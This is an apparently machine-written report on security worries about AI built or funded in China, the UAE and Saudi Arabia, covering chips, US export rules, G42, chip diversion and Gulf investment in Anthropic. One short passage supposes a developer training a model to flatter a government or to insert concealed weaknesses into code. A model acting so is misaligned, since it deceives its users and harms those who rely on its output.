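# Security worries about AI built in authoritarian-leaning states, and whether money can recruit AI researchers

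## What the worries are, and what a state needs to build advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text, images and other data. The most capable ones, which researchers call frontier models, can write software, search through documents and carry out long tasks for businesses and governments. Companies in the United States and China lead the field, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are spending heavily to join it. Governments, companies and researchers worry about powerful AI that states such as China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia build, own or pay for. Critics reply that some of this worry is based on people's race or ancestry, and not only on what these governments do.

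Where a company builds an AI model matters mostly because the local government has legal and physical power over the company, even though the finished model is a file that can run on computers anywhere. The government can tax the company, license it, demand its data or order it to change its product, and can send the police if it refuses. The machines also sit on some country's territory and use its power grid. In a country with independent courts and a free press, a company can fight an order it thinks is unlawful, and the public will probably hear about it. If the courts answer to the ruler, the company is likely to comply, and outsiders may never learn about the order.

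### A scale for regimes

An authoritarian-leaning state is one whose rulers face weak elections, weak courts and a weak press. That is a matter of degree, and political scientists try to measure it. V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy), a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to score matters such as censorship and election violence, typically with five or more experts to a question. It combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index has two parts. The electoral part covers free elections, parties, speech and association, and the liberal part covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and the power of courts and parliament to restrain the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these scores for the end of 2025:

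| Country | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank among 179 | Electoral part | Liberal part | Type of regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.74 | 0.75 | Electoral democracy |
| UAE | 0.08 | 155 | 0.10 | 0.26 | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 167 | 0.02 | 0.18 | Closed autocracy |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 0.07 | 0.14 | Closed autocracy |

A closed autocracy holds no multiparty election for its chief executive. All three such states in the table rank in the bottom seventh of the world, so "authoritarian-leaning" understates how autocratic they are. The margins of error for China and Saudi Arabia overlap, so the order among the three is less certain than it looks. The liberal part of the score is probably more relevant to AI, because it bears on whether a company could refuse its government and have a judge hear the case. The UAE scores somewhat better than China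 on that part, but still very low.

A country's position on this scale can change. The United States scored 0.75 in 2024, and V-Dem puts its 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, with 0.57 as the best estimate. Only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year fall. Most of the drop came from weaker checks on the president and from pressure on speech and the media. The election scores hardly changed, partly because they still describe the 2024 vote. Pew Research Center (2026) presents V-Dem's rating of the United States alongside those of Freedom House, which concentrates on political rights and civil liberties, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, which also counts political participation and culture. Scores can also recover, and Nord and colleagues list Brazil and Poland among the countries that have halted and reversed a decline.

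These numbers still show a very large gap between the United States and China. But people who prefer American AI because American institutions restrain the government are relying on the institutions that weakened most in 2025.

### Chips, electricity, money and people

To build its own frontier model, a state needs specialised chips, electricity to run them, money to pay for both, and people who know how to train it. Broadly, China has the electricity and the people but is short of chips. The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on foreigners for chips and expertise.

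Chips come first because so few firms can make them. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. For a frontier model, this takes tens of thousands of chips running at once. The computing power they provide is called compute. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The United States can therefore limit the supply through export controls, which are rules that forbid or license the sale of a technology to certain countries, companies or users. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself.

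Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shows why that share is hard to raise. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, and each is much weaker, so their combined computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei is short of the stacks of very fast memory that advanced chips need, which Chinese firms are only beginning to make in quantity. Export controls also keep the best chip-printing machines out of China, so its leading factory fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with TSMC's 224 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, had estimated a lag of two to three years based on an earlier Huawei chip. Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight because it is more recent and uses a detailed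 model of memory supply.

Electricity is China's greatest strength. It added more than 210 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2025, more than the Middle East Institute expected the United States to have in total by the end of 2026. The Gulf's advantages are price and speed. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, cites a Saudi solar project that will sell power at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and notes that large energy projects there can go from plan to operation within a few years. Heat offsets some of this advantage, since Gulf data centres use about 15% more power than the world average for the same computing. War may offset more of it, since Iran struck at American-operated data centres in the region after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026.

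Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one example of how these inputs combine. Its chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its computers draw 170 megawatts and that the site cost $6.4 billion. Yet it has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

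Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI reports. Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest state surpluses mostly from oil and gas, manage over $5 trillion by Alexander's count. They could not pay for the whole industry for long, but they could comfortably fund one or two leading companies. Chinese AI firms have less money of their own to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, according to Epoch AI.

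The two accounts of the Gulf disagree about talent. The Middle East Institute says the region still has to acquire a technical talent pool. Alexander counts talent as an advantage, because Gulf economies have always imported skilled workers and are good at it. He cites 2024 LinkedIn data that ranked the UAE third in the world for net migration of AI talent, and an index that gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia a combined 1.1% of the global AI workforce. Both accounts may be right, because such counts include everyone with AI skills, many of whom adapt existing models for a bank or a ministry. Far fewer people can train a frontier model from scratch. China's position is easier to judge, since Alexander places the Chinese developer DeepSeek with Anthropic among the companies well ahead of most of the world.

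The Middle East Institute argues that a country missing any one of these inputs drops out of serious competition. That seems too strong, since China competes despite a severe shortage of chips. Still, a government can learn from these shortages where it has leverage. Washington can refuse a chip export licence but has much less control over where researchers work, so whether pay can attract them matters as much to Gulf ambitions as any export rule.

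### Five worries that people run together

Someone who objects to a Gulf or Chinese AI project may be worried about any of several harms, and a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

Repression at home is the oldest of these fears. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, points to the Gulf governments' record of using technology for surveillance and for pursuing critics abroad. Their AI rules are mostly non-binding national strategies and ethical guidelines, though she grants that it is too early to say how well these will work. Alexander, who admires the Gulf model, lends her concern some support. He counts it as an advantage that Gulf governments can share data across institutions more freely than American ones, as in an Abu Dhabi app that combines nearly a thousand government services. Such pooled records would also help a security service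 track a dissident. Neither use requires a frontier model, so keeping frontier AI out of the Gulf might do little to protect dissidents.

Other people fear what a state could do beyond its borders with better weapons and intelligence work, or with a hold over countries that come to depend on its technology. The United States seeks dominance too: President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Middle East Institute quotes, sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Whether Chinese dominance would be worse depends on who restrains the dominant government, so the regime scale matters here too. In the Gulf, the same fear can be a reason to sell chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the recent American partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as a way of tying Gulf infrastructure to American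 technology instead of Chinese.

A government that trusts a buyer may still worry about diversion, in which the buyer's partners or others who aren't allowed to have controlled chips get them, or get remote access to them. Members of Congress from both parties have raised this worry about chip sales to the UAE. Diversion to China certainly happens. Epoch AI estimated its scale twice, once from chips that left legitimate supply chains and once from the resale market inside China, and the results largely overlapped. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Some of the clearest evidence concerns Malaysia, not the Gulf. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Nord and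 colleagues class Malaysia as an electoral democracy, though a borderline one. Diversion seems to depend at least as much on customs enforcement and potential profit as on the type of regime.

Hidden influence through the model itself is harder to detect. A developer could train a model to flatter a government, or to write code with a concealed weakness, and users abroad might never notice. People worry especially about Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Publishing the parameters only partly helps with detection, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

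Reputational damage is the loss of trust, staff, customers or allies that comes from ties to a partner others disapprove of. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, voiced an ethical objection to working on AI with non-democratic countries before his company sought Gulf money. The damage depends on what employees and customers believe, so a company can suffer it even if the partner never misuses anything.

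A contract clause that puts American operators in charge of a Gulf data centre may well reduce diversion to China, but it doesn't protect a Saudi blogger. Toukan expects the US to apply little pressure on that point, since the partnerships come only with commercial-grade security safeguards.

### Government, company, nationality, ancestry

People also differ, often without saying so, over whom they distrust. Toukan distrusts governments because of what their rulers have done, a complaint that would no longer be convincing if the rulers stopped.

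Security worries about a company usually come from distrust of the government that can compel it. In the late 2010s, American officials feared that mobile-network equipment from two Chinese firms, Huawei and ZTE, would allow espionage, particularly in countries that host American bases. The issue was whether the companies could refuse demands from the Chinese government, so their good intentions would not have resolved it. A company's ability to refuse depends partly on who owns it and where its staff and servers are.

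One argument for keeping all Chinese citizens off a sensitive project is that a state can withhold a citizen's passport, bar them from coming home or put pressure on their relatives. But excluding people by nationality treats refugees from a government the same as its spies, and it misses spies who hold a different passport.

Ancestry gives a government no legal hold over anyone, though people easily mistake it for nationality. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, was born in China, became an American citizen as an adult and later gave up that citizenship to become a UAE national. In explaining American concern about G42, Alexander mentions Xiao's birthplace alongside the company's early links with Chinese firms. G42 addressed those links by removing Huawei's hardware from its data centres and selling its Chinese holdings, but Xiao cannot change where he was born.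 Anyone who still suspects him on that ground alone, after two changes of nationality, is judging him by his origins. When a speaker at an AI company warns against letting "the Chinese" have a technology, the phrase could mean the Politburo, Huawei, China's 1.4 billion citizens or a colleague of Chinese descent born in Ohio, and a charge of racism often depends on which of these the speaker meant.

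## The United Arab Emirates and American AI chips

G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, once worked closely with Chinese firms. It ran Covid-19 testing with the genetics company BGI, installed Huawei equipment in its data centres and held a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. G42 is also close to the UAE government, as its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

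The Biden administration treated G42 as a security risk, and in December 2023 the company publicly broke with its Chinese partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, in a deal that included binding security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

Elizabeth Dent, who studies Gulf defence policy, argues in the Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that diplomatic assurances cannot settle the questions raised by G42's past. She thinks outsiders need to be able to verify its operations, ownership, partnerships and access to sensitive technology. Inspectors can count servers and look for Huawei equipment, although they would have to do so repeatedly. They would learn little from these visits about which old business relationships the owners maintain in private.

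### The 2025 agreements

The second Trump administration was more eager to sell chips to the UAE. In May 2025 the two countries signed a framework for cooperation on AI that opened the way to large purchases of American chips. The UAE promised to make matching investments in American data centres.

The best-known project of that month is Stargate UAE, a data centre complex that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, almost six times the power that Huawei's Horinger site draws, and it would be part of a five-gigawatt campus. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

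Exporters still needed licences to ship AI chips to the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts countries into groups. From May 2025 it enforced the licence requirement for AI chips only for certain groups and for companies with Chinese parents. The UAE was in one of those groups, D:4, which exists to restrict missile technology.

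In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved licences allowing G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting conditions.

### What 35,000 chips could train

A rough calculation for a training run of 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications) shows how much computing power this is. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that never came into force, would have begun to control finished models at that level. Nvidia rates one GB300 processor at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so the calculation assumes 40% of the rated speed.

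- Full speed of the cluster: 35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 8.75 × 10^19 operations per second.
- Speed at 40% utilisation: 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second.
- Time needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) = about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

At 30% utilisation the run would take 44 days, but it could be much shorter. Many developers now do part of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, which can nearly double the speed. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors, so if the licence counted modules, the speed would double again. A range of one to six weeks covers these possibilities.

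By the same specifications, the 35,000 chips equal about 88,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger, so a single approval gave one Emirati company about as much computing power as one of Huawei's largest sites. The approval didn't give G42 the ability to build a frontier model, because developers run many experiments before committing to a final training run and need people who can interpret the results. But an organization that already had such people could do a very large run in about a month if it gained use of the cluster.

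### The war and the July 2026 rule

The 2026 war made the UAE look more valuable to Washington, but Iran's strikes during the war made Gulf data centres look riskier. A large data centre is an easy target because it is a huge, immovable building at a known address, with power lines and cooling equipment outside. If developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model in another country, they might lose only a few hours of work in a strike, but they would need tens of thousands of other chips to finish training.

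Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia sells chips, so it would probably say this anyway. Alexander, who has no such stake, also thinks the Gulf keeps its advantages despite the war.

The UAE had supported the American campaign, which the US government calls Operation Epic Fury. On 10 July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased export controls on the country and cited that support as one reason (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, Freifeld (2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran, and adds that easing the controls creates revenue for American technology companies.

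BIS took the UAE off the missile list and a similar list for chemical and biological goods. It then moved the country into group A:5, which gets the most favourable treatment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that BIS still has to approve the recipients. Press coverage therefore went too far in describing military goods, satellites and AI hardware as licence-free for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the approved recipients.

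| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Military and other sensitive goods in the new exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud computing company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Licence rules unchanged |
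| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Licence rules unchanged |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Licence rules unchanged unless BIS approves them |

The UAE's removal from the missile list would have ended the chip licence requirement for every buyer in the country, but BIS kept the requirement for unapproved buyers by naming the UAE in the regulation.

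G42 and Core42 must apply again to keep their status if they haven't become American companies by 6 April 2027. American incorporation would give US courts more power over the companies, but not over buildings in Abu Dhabi. Other firms can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

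The most important change for G42 may be that chip sales to it no longer carry conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department capped the number of chips and attached security requirements to the licence. A licence-free sale has no such cap, and BIS has no application to attach conditions to. BIS can still withdraw its approval, but that is less precise than setting conditions and less useful once the chips have arrived.

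### The November 2026 rules

Four months later, amid a scandal over the alleged rerouting of Nvidia chips to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls again. The new rules, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A separate control applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

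BIS did not put the UAE among the five risky countries, but this matters less because unapproved buyers there already needed a licence. Malaysia had been the easier place to buy chips. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licences. This opening appeared after the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS replied in May 2026 that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

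The rules for Malaysia and the UAE differ mainly in how they treat trusted local firms. In Malaysia, the exemption covers only companies with American headquarters or parents, and it comes with reporting requirements. In the UAE, G42 and Core42 are also exempt, at least until April.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower place in the country groups, so the UAE could lose the status it had just gained. On 15 November, the day BIS announced the rules, the UAE joined the United States and eight other partners in signing an accord on protecting AI supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes a "common understanding" of which technologies are sensitive and a proposal for five working groups, which still fall far short of inspections.

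### How computing power could reach China

A company could buy servers for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and a middleman could resell some of them to China using false paperwork. The UAE is a plausible place for this because it is a major shipping hub, as BIS notes. The main safeguard is that every final recipient and user must either have BIS approval or be covered by a licence. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country who works with the local authorities to monitor trade. However, the July rule allows the purchaser and any intermediary to be companies that BIS has never approved, so somebody needs to check that the servers arrive and stay there. This is easier because Nvidia sells many of its GB300s in liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne.

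The trade records that suggest smuggling are about Malaysia, and no known smuggling case involves the chips approved for G42. If all 35,000 of those chips reached China, they would add about 13% to Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted through 2025.

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own. It could rent a cluster in another country, perhaps through a subsidiary, upload its data and training program, and download the finished model a month later, without the chips ever leaving the building. For years American export rules barely restricted this. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that cloud computing services fell outside its regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014.

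The November rule narrows the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, this allows at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

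So the threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a very large model at one site. BIS also adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit. A customer could still rent a little computing capacity at each of many unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a single model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but better for running copies of a finished one.

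The rule should apply to G42 despite its privileges. In July BIS warned that approved companies must still obey the restrictions in part 744 of its regulations on who buyers are and how they use a product. The new control on rented computing is in that part. It also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres with such customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

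Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. A Chinese company could hide behind an Emirati or Singaporean one, so BIS expects data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, are exempt. A customer could claim this exemption and train something else, so data centres may also need to monitor what customers do with their computing time.

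It is unclear how much Chinese companies did this in the Gulf before November, and its legal status is disputed. Wiley reads the earlier American controls as not barring data centres from serving such customers remotely, while Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier arrangements contestable.

Dent worries that China could gain access to the chips through a trusted partner without the partner's knowledge. For example, a technician might copy passwords while repairing a cooling system, or a supplier might install network equipment with a concealed weakness. China could then use the chips remotely or steal whatever is running on them.

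The July rule keeps government contractors off the list of approved recipients. This stops a contractor from importing its own chips without a licence, but it doesn't determine who may enter an approved agency's server room. Protecting that room takes ordinary security work, such as vetting staff, separating networks and excluding equipment from untrusted suppliers. G42's removal of Huawei hardware helps, and American operators at Stargate UAE may help too. Dent and officials in Washington fear a Chinese intrusion of this kind in the Gulf, but no public case supports that fear so far. The Washington Institute article extends the concern to Saudi Arabia, which still works with both American and Chinese technology companies.

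Anyone who steals a model's weights, the parameters of the trained model, can run it without paying to train it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second.

An operator can slow a thief by limiting outgoing traffic. At ten megabits per second, the same copy would take nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice. The service can still work under this limit because the text a model sends to its users is tiny compared with the model itself. Encryption also helps, and a developer can keep its most valuable models out of the region.

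The US government has largely left these choices to companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to send the weights of some advanced models abroad, but the November rule formally abolished that control along with most of the rule's other provisions. Nobody has publicly documented a theft of frontier weights from a Gulf data centre. This is only modestly reassuring, because the region has not hosted frontier models for long and a competent thief would try to leave no trace.

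### Whether the United States made a good bargain

American officials defend the July rule mainly as fair treatment of a military partner that has promised to prevent diversion. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, also defended the decision, presenting it as the continuation of decades of cooperation (Aletihad, *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls*, 2026). Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, goes further and argues that the new status will strengthen AI security. He also called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

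Help in a war seems to justify the military half of the rule better than the half about chips. Easier access to drone technology and military equipment could help the UAE defend itself and work with American forces. A large AI cluster for G42 would do much less to protect the country from Iranian missiles, and it would give Iran another target.

The argument about dependence is stronger. If the Gulf builds its AI industry on American chips, it will need American replacements every few years, as well as software updates and technical support, and Washington could threaten to withhold them. Dent, despite her worries, accepts that Gulf demand is an opportunity to keep American technology at the centre of the build-out. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how heavily Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have bet on a single American chipmaker, Nvidia.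 Huawei is so far behind Nvidia that the Gulf has no comparable supplier for now.

But the US also depends on the UAE. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies will have expensive operations in Abu Dhabi, and the US military wants the UAE's help against Iran. Emirati leaders know that a president who cut off the chips would hurt both the companies and the military. The threat to cut them off is most believable before a shipment, so the April 2027 deadline for G42 may be more useful than a general promise to monitor the country.

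Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, object that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. The official announcement gives this objection some support, because it says the UAE had "reaffirmed" its commitment to matching investments in American data centres, a promise that dates from May 2025. Officials could answer that the rule was in return for the UAE's support in the war. But a reward for past help gives Washington less control over what the UAE does next than a trade with conditions would have.

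Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attacked the decision on national security grounds and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, highlights the sentence in which BIS promises to look favourably on applications involving MGX. The firm had earlier invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. The payment makes the promise look bad, particularly since BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX, but it doesn't prove that the payment influenced the rule.

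Almost all of this argument is about China, but the July rule also bears on Toukan's worry about repression, because Emirati government agencies can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The new exception also covers goods that the United States restricts for "crime control", a category meant partly to keep policing and surveillance equipment away from governments that abuse human rights.

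## Gulf money: companies that refused it and companies that took it

On 2 October 2018, Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for the Washington Post, inside the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Three weeks later Saudi Arabia held the Future Investment Initiative, a conference in Riyadh where its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), courts foreign companies. Many invited guests withdrew, including the chief executives of Uber, JPMorgan Chase, BlackRock and Blackstone, the head of Google's cloud business, and the US treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin.

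Skipping a conference is a small sacrifice, and most of those who stayed away kept their Saudi business. Uber kept the $3.5 billion that the PIF had invested in 2016, and the fund's governor stayed on the company's board. Richard Branson gave up more when he suspended talks about a $1 billion Saudi investment in his space companies. The clearest example of a company refusing Saudi money is Endeavor, an American entertainment company that returned $400 million to the PIF in early 2019.

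Financiers were the first to return, beginning with Larry Fink of BlackRock, who attended a financial conference in Riyadh in April 2019. That October he, Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone and Mnuchin all went to the Future Investment Initiative, a year after they had pulled out of it. Google followed in December 2020 with a plan to offer cloud services from Saudi Arabia with Aramco, the state oil company. Two months later, American intelligence agencies published their judgement that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation to capture or kill Khashoggi, which he denies. No comparable wave of withdrawals followed. Saudi courts and elections were no freer than before, so the companies had probably been responding more to the news coverage than to the regime itself.

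### Humain and its partners

In May 2025, technology executives including Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia toured the Gulf with President Trump (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). The crown prince had just launched Humain, an AI company that the PIF owns and he chairs. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 of its GB300 chips. Google, Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker AMD announced deals with Humain in the same weeks, and Google's was worth $10 billion, according to an interview in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication.

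Saudi Arabia pledged up to $1 trillion to American companies, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). That is close to a year of the country's economic output, so much of it may never arrive. But some Saudi money has arrived. Humain recently invested in xAI, Musk's AI company, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

Two researchers at Washington think tanks explained to The Cipher Brief why the deals still troubled people. Georgia Adamson, like Toukan, worried about repression in the Gulf. Janet Egan thought it unrealistic to deal only with democracies, and recommended looking at where a partner's interests match America's and where they differ. Her approach works reasonably well for chip smuggling, because Washington can offer a government something in return for preventing it. It helps Saudi dissidents less, because both governments may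 be content to leave them out of the negotiations.

### Saudi agents inside Twitter

The Saudi government had already used access to an American technology company against dissidents, according to American prosecutors. They said it recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015, and they traced the payments to an aide to Mohammed bin Salman.

Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. He looked up the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that criticised the royal family. In return he received $200,000 through a bank account in Lebanon and a watch that he later advertised for $42,000. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at the company, allegedly viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts. One belonged to Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada who later worked with Khashoggi. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia the day after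 his managers confronted him in December 2015, and prosecutors charged him in his absence.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, laundering money, falsifying a record and committing fraud. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024. The Supreme Court later took up the question of where prosecutors could try the charge of falsifying a record, which has no bearing on whether he spied.

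Compared with the boycott, this is much stronger evidence that the worry about Gulf governments is about more than image. An email address or phone number can be enough to identify an anonymous critic, and the Saudi police can then arrest that person or their relatives. Twitter was only one of the Saudi government's sources. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, describes forensic findings that Pegasus spyware monitored Khashoggi's fiancée and other associates before and after his murder.

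But the case is weak evidence that investment is a risk. A Saudi prince's holding company owned about 5% of Twitter by late 2015, but prosecutors gave the shareholding no part in the bribery of employees. A company that refuses every Gulf investor can still have its employees recruited this way, and a ban on Saudi staff would have missed Abouammo, who was not Saudi. A company would do better to limit which employees can open user records and to log who does. AI companies have at least as much reason to take these precautions, because people's conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more than a phone number.

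### Anthropic changes its mind

In early 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. FTX had bought about 8% of the company for $500 million. The Block relayed a CNBC report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers and that executives had cited national security. Anthropic's founders did not run the sale but could reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

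The exclusion did not extend to the rest of the Gulf. A state-owned Abu Dhabi investment company was the biggest buyer, taking $500 million of the $880 million in Anthropic shares that FTX sold that March, Data Center Dynamics reported. The money went towards repaying FTX's customers, and Anthropic received none of it.

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Gulf state funds have since joined each of Anthropic's large funding rounds.

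| Date | Amount raised | Gulf state investors | Resulting value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | Qatar Investment Authority | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX | $965 billion |

Anthropic called the Qatari fund a "significant" investor in the first of these rounds, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news service, reports that the fund invested again in the next two. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) lists MGX as a co-lead investor in the February round. G42 helped found MGX, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both.

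Amodei argued in the memo that the Middle East has $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He would have preferred that no AI company take it, because each one gains by getting closer to Gulf governments than its rivals do, which he called a "race to the bottom". But the others had already started, so he thought Anthropic would only hurt itself by abstaining. He argued that it could limit the danger by accepting "purely financial" investments that gave the investor no control. These would still enrich dictators, which he called a real downside, but he thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from it.

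### Whether Anthropic needed the money

The argument about capital was plausible in July 2025. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, according to Fortune (2026), and an Abu Dhabi fund was already backing OpenAI's largest data centre project. Nobody at Anthropic could be sure that other investors would pay for the computing power it wanted.

The argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money looks weaker in hindsight. Anthropic originally wanted about $10 billion from its early 2026 round and doubled the target because investors were so keen, eWeek's *Anthropic Poised for $20B Funding Round* reported. It eventually raised $30 billion. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put MGX's expected contribution at hundreds of millions of dollars, and even $900 million would have been only 3% of the total. When Anthropic sold shares to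 the public in November, investors ordered nearly seven times as many as it was offering, according to Pereira's *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer*.

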